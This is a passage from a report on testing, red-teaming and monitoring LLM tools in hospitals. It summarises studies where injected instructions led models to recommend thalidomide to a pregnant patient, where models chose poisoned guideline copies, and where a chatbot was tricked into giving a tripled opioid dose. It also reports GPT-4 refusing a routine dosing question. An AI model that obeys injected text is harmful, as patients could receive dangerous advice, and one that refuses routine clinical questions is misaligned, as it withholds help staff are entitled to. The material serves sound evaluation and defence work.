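*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) grades potential harm on a five-step scale that combines the severity of an injury with the number of patients affected. If a summary left out a patient's blood thinner and a surgeon operated without stopping the drug, one patient could die and the hazard would be "major". The hazard would be "catastrophic" if a software fault removed blood thinners from every summary, because several patients could die. Hospitals therefore have good reason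 to log faults in the data connection separately from mistakes in the model's writing.

### Choosing cases from the hospital's own records

A published error rate is a poor guide to how a tool will perform in another hospital. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, gives hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6% in published work. It also cites a review of 30 such studies. Only two of them tested a model on data from another institution, and only one analysed the risks to patients.

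Local conditions can matter more than the model. Christopher Longhurst, chief medical officer at UC San Diego Health, estimated that the algorithm accounted for only 20% to 30% of the benefit of the hospital's sepsis warning tool, and that local factors, such as who received the alerts, accounted for the rest. His estimate was informal and concerned predictive AI rather than a language model, but the missing pathology results at Saint-Luc were also a local problem.

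A good test set has two parts. A random sample of recent patients gives an estimate of how often the tool makes errors. A set of difficult cases helps find its weak points. For a summary tool, the difficult cases might include patients with very long records, scanned letters from other hospitals or two conditions with similar names. Staff should report the results for each set separately, because combining them would exaggerate the everyday error rate.

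For tools with a fixed task, Stanford stores each test case with the patient's identifier, the part of the record to use, the prompt and an answer that clinicians have approved. It fixes the dates the record covers because records keep growing. Otherwise, a summary that was complete in March would appear to omit an operation performed in April.

Stanford's ChatEHR also has a chat window in which staff can ask anything about a patient's record, so no test set can cover every use. The team looked at what staff had asked an earlier tool and what they wanted from ChatEHR. Summaries were among the most common requests, so before release the team mainly tested the quality of ChatEHR's summaries.

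### How clinicians score the output

Asgari and colleagues carried out one of the most detailed studies of scoring. In 18 experiments with different prompts and processing steps, they had GPT-4 write a total of 450 notes from transcripts of 25 mock primary care consultations. Two doctors from a group of 50 checked each note. They marked any sentence the transcript didn't support as a hallucination, and any relevant part of the transcript missing from the note as an omission. They rated an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician with over 20 years' experience settled disagreements.

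Asgari and colleagues found that 1.47% of the sentences in the notes contained hallucinations and 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts were omitted from the notes. A note had about 29 sentences and a transcript about 110, so each note had about 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions on average. They emphasise that hallucinations were more likely to be major (44%, against 17% of omissions), but omissions were so much more common that they made up 286 of the 370 major errors.

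The averages include some versions that performed badly. In one of the best experiments, 25 notes had two major hallucinations and no major omissions. But the team refined its prompts on the same small set of consultations, so the results may be worse on new ones. Asgari and colleagues worked at Tortus AI and were testing its product, although they published their failed experiments as well as the successful ones.

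Omissions are harder to find when a model summarises a patient's full record than when it summarises a consultation transcript, because few reviewers have time to read a thousand pages for every summary. Before seeing the model's summary, a clinician can list the facts that a good one must contain, such as current medicines, allergies and unfinished investigations. Reviewers can then check the summary against the list.

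Hospitals also need to know whether their reviewers agree with each other. Suppose two clinicians each check the same 100 summaries and each find a serious error in ten, but only five of these are the same summaries. They agree on 90 of the 100, which sounds impressive. But two people who each picked ten summaries at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for chance:

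kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With a kappa of 0.44, the clinicians probably need a clearer definition of a serious error, with examples, before they continue.

Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies. Only five used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between reviewers, and three used another common measure. Only 41 stated that they hid from reviewers whether a person or a model had written the text. In studies of clinical decision support, the medians were two reviewers and 22 outputs.

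The QUEST framework groups 17 qualities under five headings, which cover how good the information is, how well the model understands and reasons, its style and tone, the risk of harm, and how far users trust it. The framework helps a hospital notice qualities it might have forgotten, such as whether the information is up to date. But a summary of a patient's record doesn't need high marks for empathy, and averaging all 17 scores could hide a dangerous weakness behind good style. Duke Health reports that, in its own research, an LLM's responses did well on tone and readability but had gaps in completeness.

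Averages can also hide bad results within a single quality, so the share of low scores is more informative than the average when judging safety. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, clinicians scored notes for completeness from 1 to 5. The LLM's notes averaged 4.00, close to the physicians' 4.16, but 8% of the scores for the LLM's notes were a 2, compared with 2% for the physicians' notes.

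### Using a second LLM as a judge

Checking summaries by hand is slow, so Stanford used a second LLM, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to check ChatEHR's summaries. Software cuts the summary and the patient's record into overlapping passages of 500 characters. For each passage of the summary, it finds up to 200 passages of the record that are closest in meaning. Gemini then decides whether those passages support each clinical fact in the summary. It sorts unsupported facts into hallucinations, which have no basis in the record, and inaccuracies, which contradict it.

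The judge checked 447 summaries from July 2025, during the pilot phase, and found an average of 0.74 hallucinations and 1.75 inaccuracies per summary. Human reviewers found that most of the errors involved the order of events, numbers such as lab results, who had done something, or the purpose of the patient's care. The averages don't separate harmless errors from dangerous ones, so naming the wrong author for a note counts as much as giving the wrong potassium level.

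This method cannot detect omissions, because the judge only checks what the summary contains. A summary that left out a cancer diagnosis could get a perfect score. The judge may also wrongly flag a statement as a hallucination when the software fails to find the passage that supports it.

A hospital should rely on a judge only if it agrees with clinicians. Shah and colleagues do not report how often their judge did. Clinicians did check a different automated step, which sorted users' requests by type of task, and they agreed with only about 70% to 74% of the labels.

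To test a judge, a hospital could ask two clinicians to label a few hundred facts, then compare the judge with the clinicians and the clinicians with each other. The facts need to include plenty of real errors, because if only 5% were wrong, a judge that approved everything would still be right 95% of the time.

In 2024, Tam and colleagues considered LLM judges problematic and expected human reviewers to remain the gold standard for the near future. Models have improved a lot since then, but LLM judges overlook omissions because of the method, not the model. As a compromise, Asgari and colleagues propose that an LLM do the first check and clinicians review a sample of its decisions.

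### Silent runs, pilots and the decision to release

In a silent run, the tool summarises real patients' records and staff check the summaries afterwards, but nobody uses them in the patients' care. This is a safe way to find faults in the data connection, and it might have exposed Saint-Luc's missing pathology results before any doctor relied on an answer. A silent run can't show how clinicians would use the summaries, so hospitals also need a pilot.

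Stanford piloted two fixed-task summary tools in 2024 and ChatEHR's chat window in 2025. The table compares them with Saint-Luc's pilot.

| Tool and stage | What staff checked | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Luc assistant, pilot | 47 ratings from 28 physicians' use | 25 positive, 22 negative | Release across the hospital |
| Stanford pre-visit summaries, pilot | Summaries for 29 patients of 3 physicians | Two-thirds usable | Lessons for later tools |
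| Stanford nursing shift summaries, pilot | Drafts that 6 nurses scored | One-eighth usable | Major changes needed to prompts and data |
| ChatEHR chat, pilot phase | 447 summaries | 2.49 unsupported claims per summary | Release to about 7,000 clinicians |
| ChatEHR chat, after release | 719 summaries | 2.33 unsupported claims per summary | Continued use |

The two 2024 pilots took place in the same health system, but one tool produced usable summaries far more often than the other. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a model that summarises clinic letters well will also summarise a nursing shift well.

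Stanford's executives saw the results of the ChatEHR pilot in August 2025 and approved the tool's release the following month. They accepted an average of about 2.5 unsupported claims per summary, and Shah and colleagues do not mention a required limit. The decision may still have been reasonable. Earlier research cited by Asgari and colleagues found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. Clinicians could also open the record themselves, and Stanford required users to watch a training video that told them to verify the output. But ChatEHR did not yet link each fact to its place in the record, which made verification slower. A hospital that sets its limit before the pilot is less likely to accept a poor result just because staff like the tool.

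Staff can misjudge how much time a tool saves. Stanford also piloted MedAgentBrief, which drafts discharge summaries. According to epocrates, 11 hospital doctors received drafts by email for ten weeks and could use, edit or ignore them. The doctors thought they saved more than ten minutes per summary, but the measured savings were at most 2.9 minutes for five of the seven doctors in the analysis, and chance could explain the difference.

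Stanford (2026) reports that feedback on 100 of the summaries identified omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. Hallucinations may have been much rarer than omissions partly because MedAgentBrief includes a step that checks for them. Doctors rated 88 unedited summaries as harmless, 21 as capable of mild harm and one as capable of moderate harm. These ratings total 110, so some summaries may have received more than one. In the most serious case, the draft did not mention that the patient had already finished a course of antibiotics and was taking new ones for a different reason. Independent reviewers later decided that this draft posed no risk.

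### What a test with no serious errors can prove

A hospital can review 300 randomly chosen summaries, find no serious errors, and still have serious errors in the rest. If 1% of all summaries had one, the chance of finding none in 300 would be about 5% (0.99^300). The review therefore makes a rate above 1% unlikely, but it cannot rule out a rate just below that. If the hospital produces 10,000 summaries a month, this could still mean almost 100 serious errors every month.

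When a test finds no errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives an approximate upper limit for the true error rate, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this shortcut the "rule of three". To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the hospital would need to review about 3,000 summaries without finding a serious error. Similarly, Asgari and colleagues found no major omissions in the 25 notes from their experiment, but the true rate could still be as high as about 11% of notes.

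The rule also assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only 80%, the limit for 300 summaries rises from 1% to about 1.25%. The limit applies only to the kinds of patients in the sample. If 30 of the 300 patients had records partly in another language, the limit for that group would be about 10%.

### Why tools inside vendor platforms are hard to test

A test environment, or sandbox, lets staff repeat the same 300 cases after each change, which would be impractical in a live system. Without a sandbox, a hospital's first real test of a tool may be on its patients. Fewer than half of the health systems in UPMC's survey had a sandbox.

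UPMC built its Ahavi platform so that staff could test outside suppliers' models before deployment. The platform holds deidentified patient data, meaning records without names and other identifying details. Testing on this data can reveal many errors in a model's output, but not how a tired doctor will respond to them. Deidentification can also change dates, which would make it harder to test for mistakes in the order of events, one of ChatEHR's common errors.

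Epic released software for validating AI models in 2024. It automatically collects the data needed to compare a model's results with what happened to patients, and breaks down performance by age, sex and ethnicity. Hospitals can also use it for models from other companies. Axios' *Epic releases first open-source tool to test, monitor AI models* (2024) reported that Duke Health and University of Wisconsin Health planned to study it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic releases open-source AI validation tool for health systems*, the software could not validate generative AI at first. Epic has since added a tool for assessing AI-generated patient summaries. This could save hospitals a lot of work. But Epic also sells summary features, so hospitals that test them with Epic's software should still have their own clinicians check a sample.

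Many LLM features remain hard to test because they only work inside the vendor's platform. Staff may have to open one patient's record at a time and copy out each summary. They may not know which documents the software sent to the model, so they cannot tell whether the model ignored a pathology report or never received it. The vendor may also change the prompt between the first test and the second. Saint-Luc decided to host its own models partly because vendor services did not allow enough customisation and validation. Its server cost $400,000, but Griot and colleagues estimate that a hospital could run smaller models on hardware costing less than $50,000.

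Some features start running before anyone has planned a test. In *Activated, Not Audited* (2026), Idem Labs estimates that 70% to 80% of AI deployments arrive switched on by default. Idem Labs argues for third-party evaluation, so it has an interest in a high figure. A hospital can reduce the risk of running untested features by asking vendors to deliver new ones switched off.

### Monitoring after release

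*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford's monitoring plans, which cover system integrity, performance and impact. For a tool that writes summaries, integrity means that the software runs properly and retrieves the right documents, performance means that the summaries are accurate, and impact means that they still help clinicians or patients. Each plan states what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes and what they should do.

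Performance is the hardest part to monitor, because users report few errors. If 1% of the roughly 20,000 answers that Saint-Luc's assistant gave between May and October contained a serious error, that would be about 200 answers. If users were no more likely to rate those answers than any others, the hospital would have heard about only two of them.

User ratings can also be more favourable than the results of a direct check. At Stanford, about 5% of ChatEHR users gave feedback, and 73% of their ratings for summaries of a patient's history were positive. Yet the judge found at least two unsupported claims in about half of the summaries it checked. Some of those claims were probably trivial, but users may also have missed important errors.

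Checking a random sample of conversations avoids relying on users to notice errors. Stanford applied its LLM judge to 10% of ChatEHR conversations from September to December 2025. The error rate was close to the rate before release, so there was no sign that the tool performed worse with many more users. But like the first check, this one did not detect omissions, so a clinician would need to review some of the summaries to find them.

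Hospitals can also track how often users edit or reject a draft. A sudden rise in edits may be the first sign of a problem. A fall is harder to interpret, because the drafts may have improved or clinicians may have stopped reading them carefully. To find out which, staff should compare a sample of unedited drafts with the records or, for an ambient scribe, with the recording or transcript. *IMPACC Monitoring* describes how the University of California, San Francisco used its scribe to pilot a way of choosing such measures, with safety, equity and effects on workflow as priorities.

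One good incident report can reveal a fault that affects many patients. At Saint-Luc, users can flag a hallucination, an omission or an irrelevant answer, and add a comment. The project team handles urgent reports as they arrive and reviews all reported incidents every month. It also records which version of the model produced each answer, because otherwise it might investigate an error that the current model no longer makes.

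Few published studies describe monitoring after deployment; Ferreira and Rosa found that only 9 of their 78 did. Even detailed accounts may focus on usage. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, a record-search tool at Duke, and lists incident reporting and monitoring among the requirements for a wider release, but the study did not measure Scout's accuracy again.

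Cost is probably part of the reason. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement warns that most health systems lack the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. It describes organisations where a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist share responsibility for each model, an arrangement that a small hospital may find hard to match.

### When to retest and when to switch the tool off

A tool can get worse even if nobody at the hospital changes it. Scientific American reports a researcher's view that several clinical algorithms performed worse during the pandemic, including one at Penn Medicine. Those algorithms were not LLMs that write summaries, but summaries can get worse too. For example, if a laboratory renamed its reports, the software might stop finding them. Stanford checks for this by periodically retrieving some test patients' records again and comparing them with the stored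 versions.

Changes to the model or prompt need a new test, even when they look like improvements. Asgari and colleagues tried a change that seemed likely to improve accuracy, making the model extract a list of facts from the transcript before it wrote the note. Major hallucinations across 25 notes rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47, so the team rejected the change. A vendor that made a similar change without testing it could pass the errors on to every customer.

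Stanford reruns the stored test cases for each of its fixed-task tools whenever the LLM behind it changes. Saint-Luc tests a new model on medical exam questions and its own tasks, then gives it to the EHR champions for a set period and uses their feedback to decide whether everyone else gets it. A hospital that buys its tool can only retest it if it knows the model has changed, so its contract should require the vendor to give notice and, ideally, access to the new version before it goes live.

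The hospital also needs to decide in advance what would make it switch the tool off. Some events justify stopping at once, such as a summary that includes another patient's diagnosis. For less obvious problems, it can set a limit based on regular samples. Suppose clinicians review 50 random summaries a month, and the hospital pauses the tool if they find two or more serious errors. This is how often the rule would lead to a pause:

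| True rate of serious errors | Chance of a pause in any month |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 4% | 60% |
| 10% | 97% |

The rule would catch a severe decline quickly but could miss a moderate one for a month or two. It would also cause about one unnecessary pause a year if the hospital considered a 1% rate acceptable. A larger sample would reduce both problems but take more of the clinicians' time. Whatever the limit, someone on duty needs the authority and technical access to switch the tool off, and staff need enough practice without it to work safely when it is off.

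## What do healthcare red teams do, and what do they find?

Red teams search for a tool's failures, including rare ones that a random sample of a few hundred outputs would probably miss. A hospital can use such a sample to estimate how often the tool fails. Red teaming comes from cybersecurity, where organisations pay people to try to break into their systems before criminals do.

Red teaming in healthcare covers two kinds of work. In clinical red teaming, testers act as ordinary staff or patients and look for reasonable questions that draw harmful answers. For example, a doctor might ask about surgery for knee pain, and the model might recommend a knee replacement even though the symptoms point to a nerve problem in the back. In security red teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make the tool reveal patient data, break its safety rules or follow instructions hidden in a document.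 A hospital needs both, because a tool that resists every attack can still give a nurse the wrong dose. The 2024 survey, in which at most a quarter of organisations reported red teaming, did not distinguish between the two.

### How an exercise works

Red teams start by setting the scope of the exercise. In *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare*, Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues (2025) describe a workshop they ran in August 2024. Beforehand, they answered a published list of questions about which models to test, what safeguards those models already had, what kind of user to imagine and what would count as a finding. They decided to look for realistic clinical questions whose answers could plausibly lead to harm. A hospital testing its own tool should also test the software around the model, where Saint-Luc's fault lay.

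The team then lists the harms that matter. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) used four categories: safety, privacy, accuracy and bias, which included repeating a stereotype. Privacy depends on context, since a patient's name belongs in a summary for the ward but not in a letter to a colleague at the patient's workplace.

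At Chang and colleagues' event, every table had at least one clinician and one computer scientist or engineer. The clinicians contributed difficult cases from practice, and the technical participants knew how wording affects a model. In *Red-Teaming Healthcare AI*, Webb, who works for the patient-facing AI vendor Pager Health, recommends adding lawyers, security experts and customer service staff.

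Realistic prompts keep the findings relevant. Chang and colleagues asked participants to avoid commands that nobody would give in real care, and supplied fictional medical notes so that no patient data went into a public chatbot. At the 2024 workshop, each group's clinician described their normal work, and the group then wrote questions that might come up in it.

Reviewers then have to decide which answers are harmful, and how harmful. In Chang and colleagues' study, two medically trained reviewers checked each answer, and a third settled disagreements. Two physicians' ratings often differ by 30% to 40% or more, according to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026). Chang and colleagues recorded the type of harm but not its severity, so an irrelevant reference counted as much as a mistake about a heart attack. A hospital deciding what to fix first needs a severity scale, such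 as the five-step one that Asgari and colleagues use.

The final steps are to fix the failures and test again. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, lists red teaming among the ways to reduce hallucinations, but it helps only if somebody acts on the findings. A vendor might change the product's instructions, add a guardrail or remove a feature. A developer can also use adversarial questions in training, and *SafeMed-R1* (2026) describes using about 10,000. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends turning selected failures into repeatable tests, which staff can run after every update.

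A retest should include reworded versions of the original prompt, because a fix may work only for the exact wording. It should also include ordinary requests, because a tool that has become more cautious may start refusing them. In the exercise by Chang and colleagues, GPT-4 refused a routine question about an antidepressant dose for a 92-year-old woman.

### What clinicians found in earlier models

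Chang and colleagues brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals, who wrote 376 prompts. The team ran the prompts on three versions of ChatGPT from late 2023 and later on GPT-4o. Reviewers judged 20.1% of the 1,504 answers inappropriate. The rate was 25.8% for GPT-3.5, 16.5% for GPT-4, 17.8% for GPT-4 with internet access and 20.4% for GPT-4o. About half of the inappropriate answers contained inaccuracies, a third showed bias, a quarter posed a safety risk and a tenth broke privacy. Some answers fell into more than one category.

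Reviewers rejected the models' paperwork at least as often as their clinical advice. They rejected 22.7% of summaries and 22.7% of drafted notes, compared with 16.1% of treatment plans. One answer stated that a patient had never been pregnant, although her notes listed a caesarean section. When testers changed only a patient's race, gender or name, the advice sometimes changed. The models stressed empathy when the patient was White, and documentation that would protect the doctor from a lawsuit when the patient was Black.

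Newer versions were not always safer. For 81 prompts (21.5%), GPT-3.5 gave an appropriate answer and at least one newer version did not. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time and only one of the newer versions had to fail. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the failure rates don't describe current ones. The prompts are public, so a hospital can still run them on a current model, but its developer may have trained on them, which would make a good result less reassuring.

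The August 2024 workshop was smaller, with 46 participants, 18 of whom had a clinical background. They worked in 12 groups for about two hours. They could test GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B, and they reported 32 prompts that drew potentially harmful answers. Hallucinations and misread images were the most common problems, with six cases each. Five cases involved incorrect medical knowledge, and another five involved anchoring, in which the model fixes on a misleading detail. One group uploaded the same X-ray twice, as if from before and after surgery, and GPT-4o described how much straighter the spine had become. The groups mainly reported failures, so their reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

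Two to four months later, Balazadeh and colleagues ran the prompts again, on the original models and on others:

| Model | Failures first found on this model that recurred | Failures found on other models that also occurred here |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8 of 9 | 16 of 22 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4 of 5 | 11 of 21 |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 17 | 4 of 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 of 6 | 14 of 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | Not in the workshop | 17 of 26 |

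Of 37 failures, 27 recurred on the model where testers had first found them. The other ten may have disappeared because the model had changed, or because it happened to give a better answer that time. If a model gives a harmful answer half the time and a fix does nothing, a single retest still has a 50% chance of showing no failure. Five retests would show at least one failure about 97% of the time.

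Failures that testers found on one model also occurred on other models in 62 of 103 attempts. A hospital that switches to another model should therefore keep its old tests.

### Averages and worst cases in newer models

Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, tested 11 models on 690 fictional scenarios that clinicians had written. Some scenarios left out context, contained contradictions or changed the patient's demographic details. GPT-5 scored each answer on seven qualities, which the team combined into a score from 0 to 1, and people checked about 10% of the answers. These are the results for seven of the models:

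| Model | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| X-BAI | 0.984 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.979 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.973 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.948 | 0.47 |
| CALM v3 | 0.926 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.887 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.791 | 0.00 |

An answer could earn most of the marks and still leave out the most important step, such as sending the patient to hospital, so an average of 0.98 does not mean that 98% of the answers were safe.

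Feier and colleagues argue that a model's worst answers and the spread of its scores are better guides to safety than its average score, because one missed emergency can outweigh many good answers. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, had the third-highest average but scored zero at least once, while GPT-3.5 Turbo had the second-lowest average but never scored below 0.53.

The lowest score depends on one answer out of 690, so a single unlucky response or scoring mistake can produce it. That makes it weak evidence that GPT-3.5 Turbo is the safer model. Counting the answers that fall below an agreed safety limit would give a hospital a steadier measure of rare failures.

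Scores also varied by subject. They averaged 0.97 or higher for following guidelines, but only 0.79 to 0.83 for the hardest topics, which included liability and medical coding and billing. In scenarios about fairness, errors rose by 10% to 20% when the patient's demographic details changed.

All nine researchers work for John Snow Labs, which sells medical language models, so an independent team should repeat the test. The best-known models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones.

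### Testing for prompt injection

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes direct prompt injection, in which the user types the harmful instruction, as well as indirect prompt injection, such as a hidden line in a referral letter.

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between patients and three small commercial models. Half of the conversations contained an injected instruction. The models gave an unsafe recommendation in 94.4% of those conversations and in 3.7% of the others. Two of the three models recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in every attempt.

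In October 2025, Lee and colleagues tried the thalidomide scenario on three larger models. The injection worked in all five attempts on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. No model recommended the drug without the injection. With so few attempts, five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 48%, but even that rate would be alarming for a drug this dangerous.

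These tests assume that the attacker can already alter the messages sent to the model, for example through malicious code in the patient's browser. They show what could happen after such a break-in, but not how likely one is. Lee and colleagues also tested general models rather than a hospital's finished product, which might have further controls.

An attacker could also tamper with the reference material a tool relies on. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 500 clinical cases, each with a real guideline excerpt and an altered copy. The models chose the altered copy in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions, when random guessing would give 50%. They did worse on the most dangerous changes, such as a deleted allergy warning or a wrong dose, choosing the altered copy 54.2% to 61.7% of the time. A hospital therefore cannot count on the model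 to notice tampering and needs to control who can edit the guidelines the model uses.

### Tests of hospitals' and vendors' own products

Few health systems or vendors have published red-team results for products in use. One exception is the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, which built GPT4DFCI, an internal tool for research and operations, on OpenAI's models. *Red Teaming for Generative AI* (Wen, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise there in November 2024. The 42 participants came from hospitals, universities, companies and government, and the hospital's AI committee exempted them from the usual rules of use for the event.

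The exercise mostly concerned copyright, because Microsoft's offer of legal protection to its customers depends on such testing. Participants made 156 attempts to extract protected text. Of the attempts on books, 23% succeeded, but these produced only dedications and short passages. No attempt reproduced a news article, a scientific article or a clinical note word for word. The clinical notes came from a research dataset, so the exercise did not show whether the tool could leak the records of Dana-Farber's own patients. In January 2025 the hospital added an instruction telling the model to avoid copyright infringement. Wen and colleagues call this a first step and do not report a retest.

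The US Defense Department ran a larger exercise in 2024 with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence to test uses of LLMs that the department was still considering. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* reports that clinicians and analysts used fictional cases to test three LLMs on summarising notes and giving medical advice. The Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) reports over 200 participants and over 800 findings. Officials mentioned demographic bias but did not name the models and disclosed little else. Readers cannot calculate a failure rate without the number of prompts, and many of the findings may describe the same fault.

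Companies' own accounts are even harder to assess. Webb says that Pager Health tests against pass/fail thresholds and that its safeguards showed "strong performance" in detecting emergencies, resisting attacks and monitoring hallucinations, but does not give the thresholds or the results.

Outside testers and a product's maker may disagree about which system was tested. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026) reports that Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, got a Doctronic chatbot to produce dangerous medical guidance, including a tripled opioid dose. Doctronic and Utah's AI office replied that the pilot uses a different system, which Doctronic says can only renew existing prescriptions from a list of 190 drugs and cannot change a dose. Mindgard said it could neither prove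 nor disprove that another version existed. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports Mindgard's claim that the flaws remained after it warned Doctronic.

Mindgard showed that the chatbot could write a dangerous dose, which is a fault in a product that gives medical advice. It did not show that the dose could reach a pharmacy. To find that out, testers would need access to the pilot system and would have to follow a request through to the prescription.

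### People and programs as testers

Exercises with human testers take a lot of time. Participants in the 2024 workshop spent about 92 hours in total finding 32 failing prompts, or roughly three hours per prompt, and the organisers then had to review the results.

Programs can test much more. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, used AI agents to test 15 models, with more than 100,000 scored tasks. In one test, the agents took exam questions that a model had answered correctly, altered them and adapted to the model's replies for up to five rounds. The models eventually answered 94% of the questions incorrectly. Even the most resistant model failed on 69%. On more realistic open-ended cases, the six best models failed 76% of the time on average.

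The number of attempts helps explain these high rates. If each round independently had a 43% chance of success, five rounds would succeed at least once on 94% of questions (1 − 0.57^5). The real rounds were not independent, because the agents learned from each reply, but the effect is similar. A doctor who asks a question once is much less likely to see a failure than an attacker who tries repeatedly.

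Deciding what counts as a failure is harder to automate. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 answers from two general-purpose models. For one model, the judges classed between 1.9% and 7.7% of answers as failures, while a human reviewer classed 5.0% as failures. All eight judges agreed on 89% of the answers from both models, but they disagreed on 39 of the 48 that the human reviewer considered harmful. The human labels came from one person, and the answers were not medical.

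Clinicians found a similar weakness in the test by Feier and colleagues. The automated judge scored answers too highly when they sounded kind but left out an urgent step, in cases involving chest pain, suicidal thoughts and drug interactions. It also missed some recommendations that changed with the patient's demographic details for no clinical reason. People checked all the high-risk scenarios but only a sample of the routine ones, so some of these mistakes may remain in the scores. The judge, GPT-5, was also one of the models tested and may have given higher scores to answers in its own style.

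In automated testing, good LLM judges are expensive to run at scale, according to a practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026). It would make sense for clinicians to find new kinds of failure and for programs to try hundreds of variations, repeating them after each update.

The main exercises differ so much that it makes little sense to compare their results directly:

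| Exercise | Who or what looked for failures | Who or what judged the answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 80 people | Medically trained reviewers | 20.1% of answers inappropriate |
| Balazadeh and colleagues | 46 people | Participants | 32 failing prompts, no rate |
| Wen and colleagues | 42 people | People | Up to 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the material |
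| Feier and colleagues | Clinicians' scenarios, some with alterations | GPT-5, with people checking 10% | Average scores from 0.791 to 0.984 |
| Pan and colleagues | AI agents | Automated scoring | 94% of correct exam answers became wrong |

### Why a red team's failure rate is not the error rate in daily use

Red teams choose prompts that they expect to cause trouble, so the failure rate among those prompts is usually much higher than the rate in ordinary work. Suppose that 1% of the questions staff ask resemble the red team's prompts, and the tool fails on 20% of these. If it fails on 0.5% of all other questions, the overall rate is:

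0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.5% = about 0.7%

The red team can provide only the 20%. The hospital has to estimate the other figures from samples of real use, and those figures may be worse than it expects. A red team that tests with tidy fictional notes could miss a fault that affects thousands of real records.

The two kinds of figure can differ widely, as results from Utah show. The state's commerce department has said that Doctronic's recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). Even if Mindgard tested the same system, its findings and this figure could both be correct, because very few patients asking for a routine renewal try to deceive the software.

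Error rates in daily use are not always low, however. *From model failure to system harm* describes a study of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where reviewers found actively harmful LLM recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final documentation. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days. Harmful advice does not always lead to harm, because clinicians may reject it or the patient may recover anyway. The LLM may also have prevented some harm, since reviewers found that an existing risk had been fully dealt with in 118 encounters.

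An average failure rate can understate the danger of deliberate attacks. An attacker who finds one method that works can use it repeatedly, so a tool that blocks 99 attacks out of 100 is still vulnerable to the last one. A hospital should treat any attack that exposes patient records as a fault to fix, even if it worked only once in the exercise.

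## How do guardrails work, and how much do they stop?

If a red team finds dangerous answers that a hospital cannot train out of the model, the hospital can sometimes block them with a guardrail. In healthcare, "guardrails" often means organisational rules. Lubell, in *AI is moving fast. Health systems need guardrails*, uses the word for committees, approved tools and clean data. *Safeguarding large language models*, a survey of software guardrails, describes programmable measures that sit between users and a model and keep the model within an organisation's principles.

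Programmers can build these controls as rules, classifiers or LLMs. A rule applies a fixed test, such as whether a message contains a word from a list. It behaves predictably but misses anything nobody thought to include. A classifier is a model, usually a small one, trained on labelled examples to score text, for instance on how likely it is to describe an emergency. Someone has to choose the score at which it blocks. A second LLM can read a whole conversation and weigh the context, but it is slower, costs more and can also make mistakes.

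### One patient message through a guarded chatbot

Suppose a patient writes to a maternity clinic's chatbot: "This is Maria Lopez, born 4 March 1994. I'm 30 weeks pregnant and my knee hurts. Can I take ibuprofen?" Doctors generally advise against ibuprofen this late in pregnancy, so the chatbot should tell her not to take it unless her doctor has told her to.

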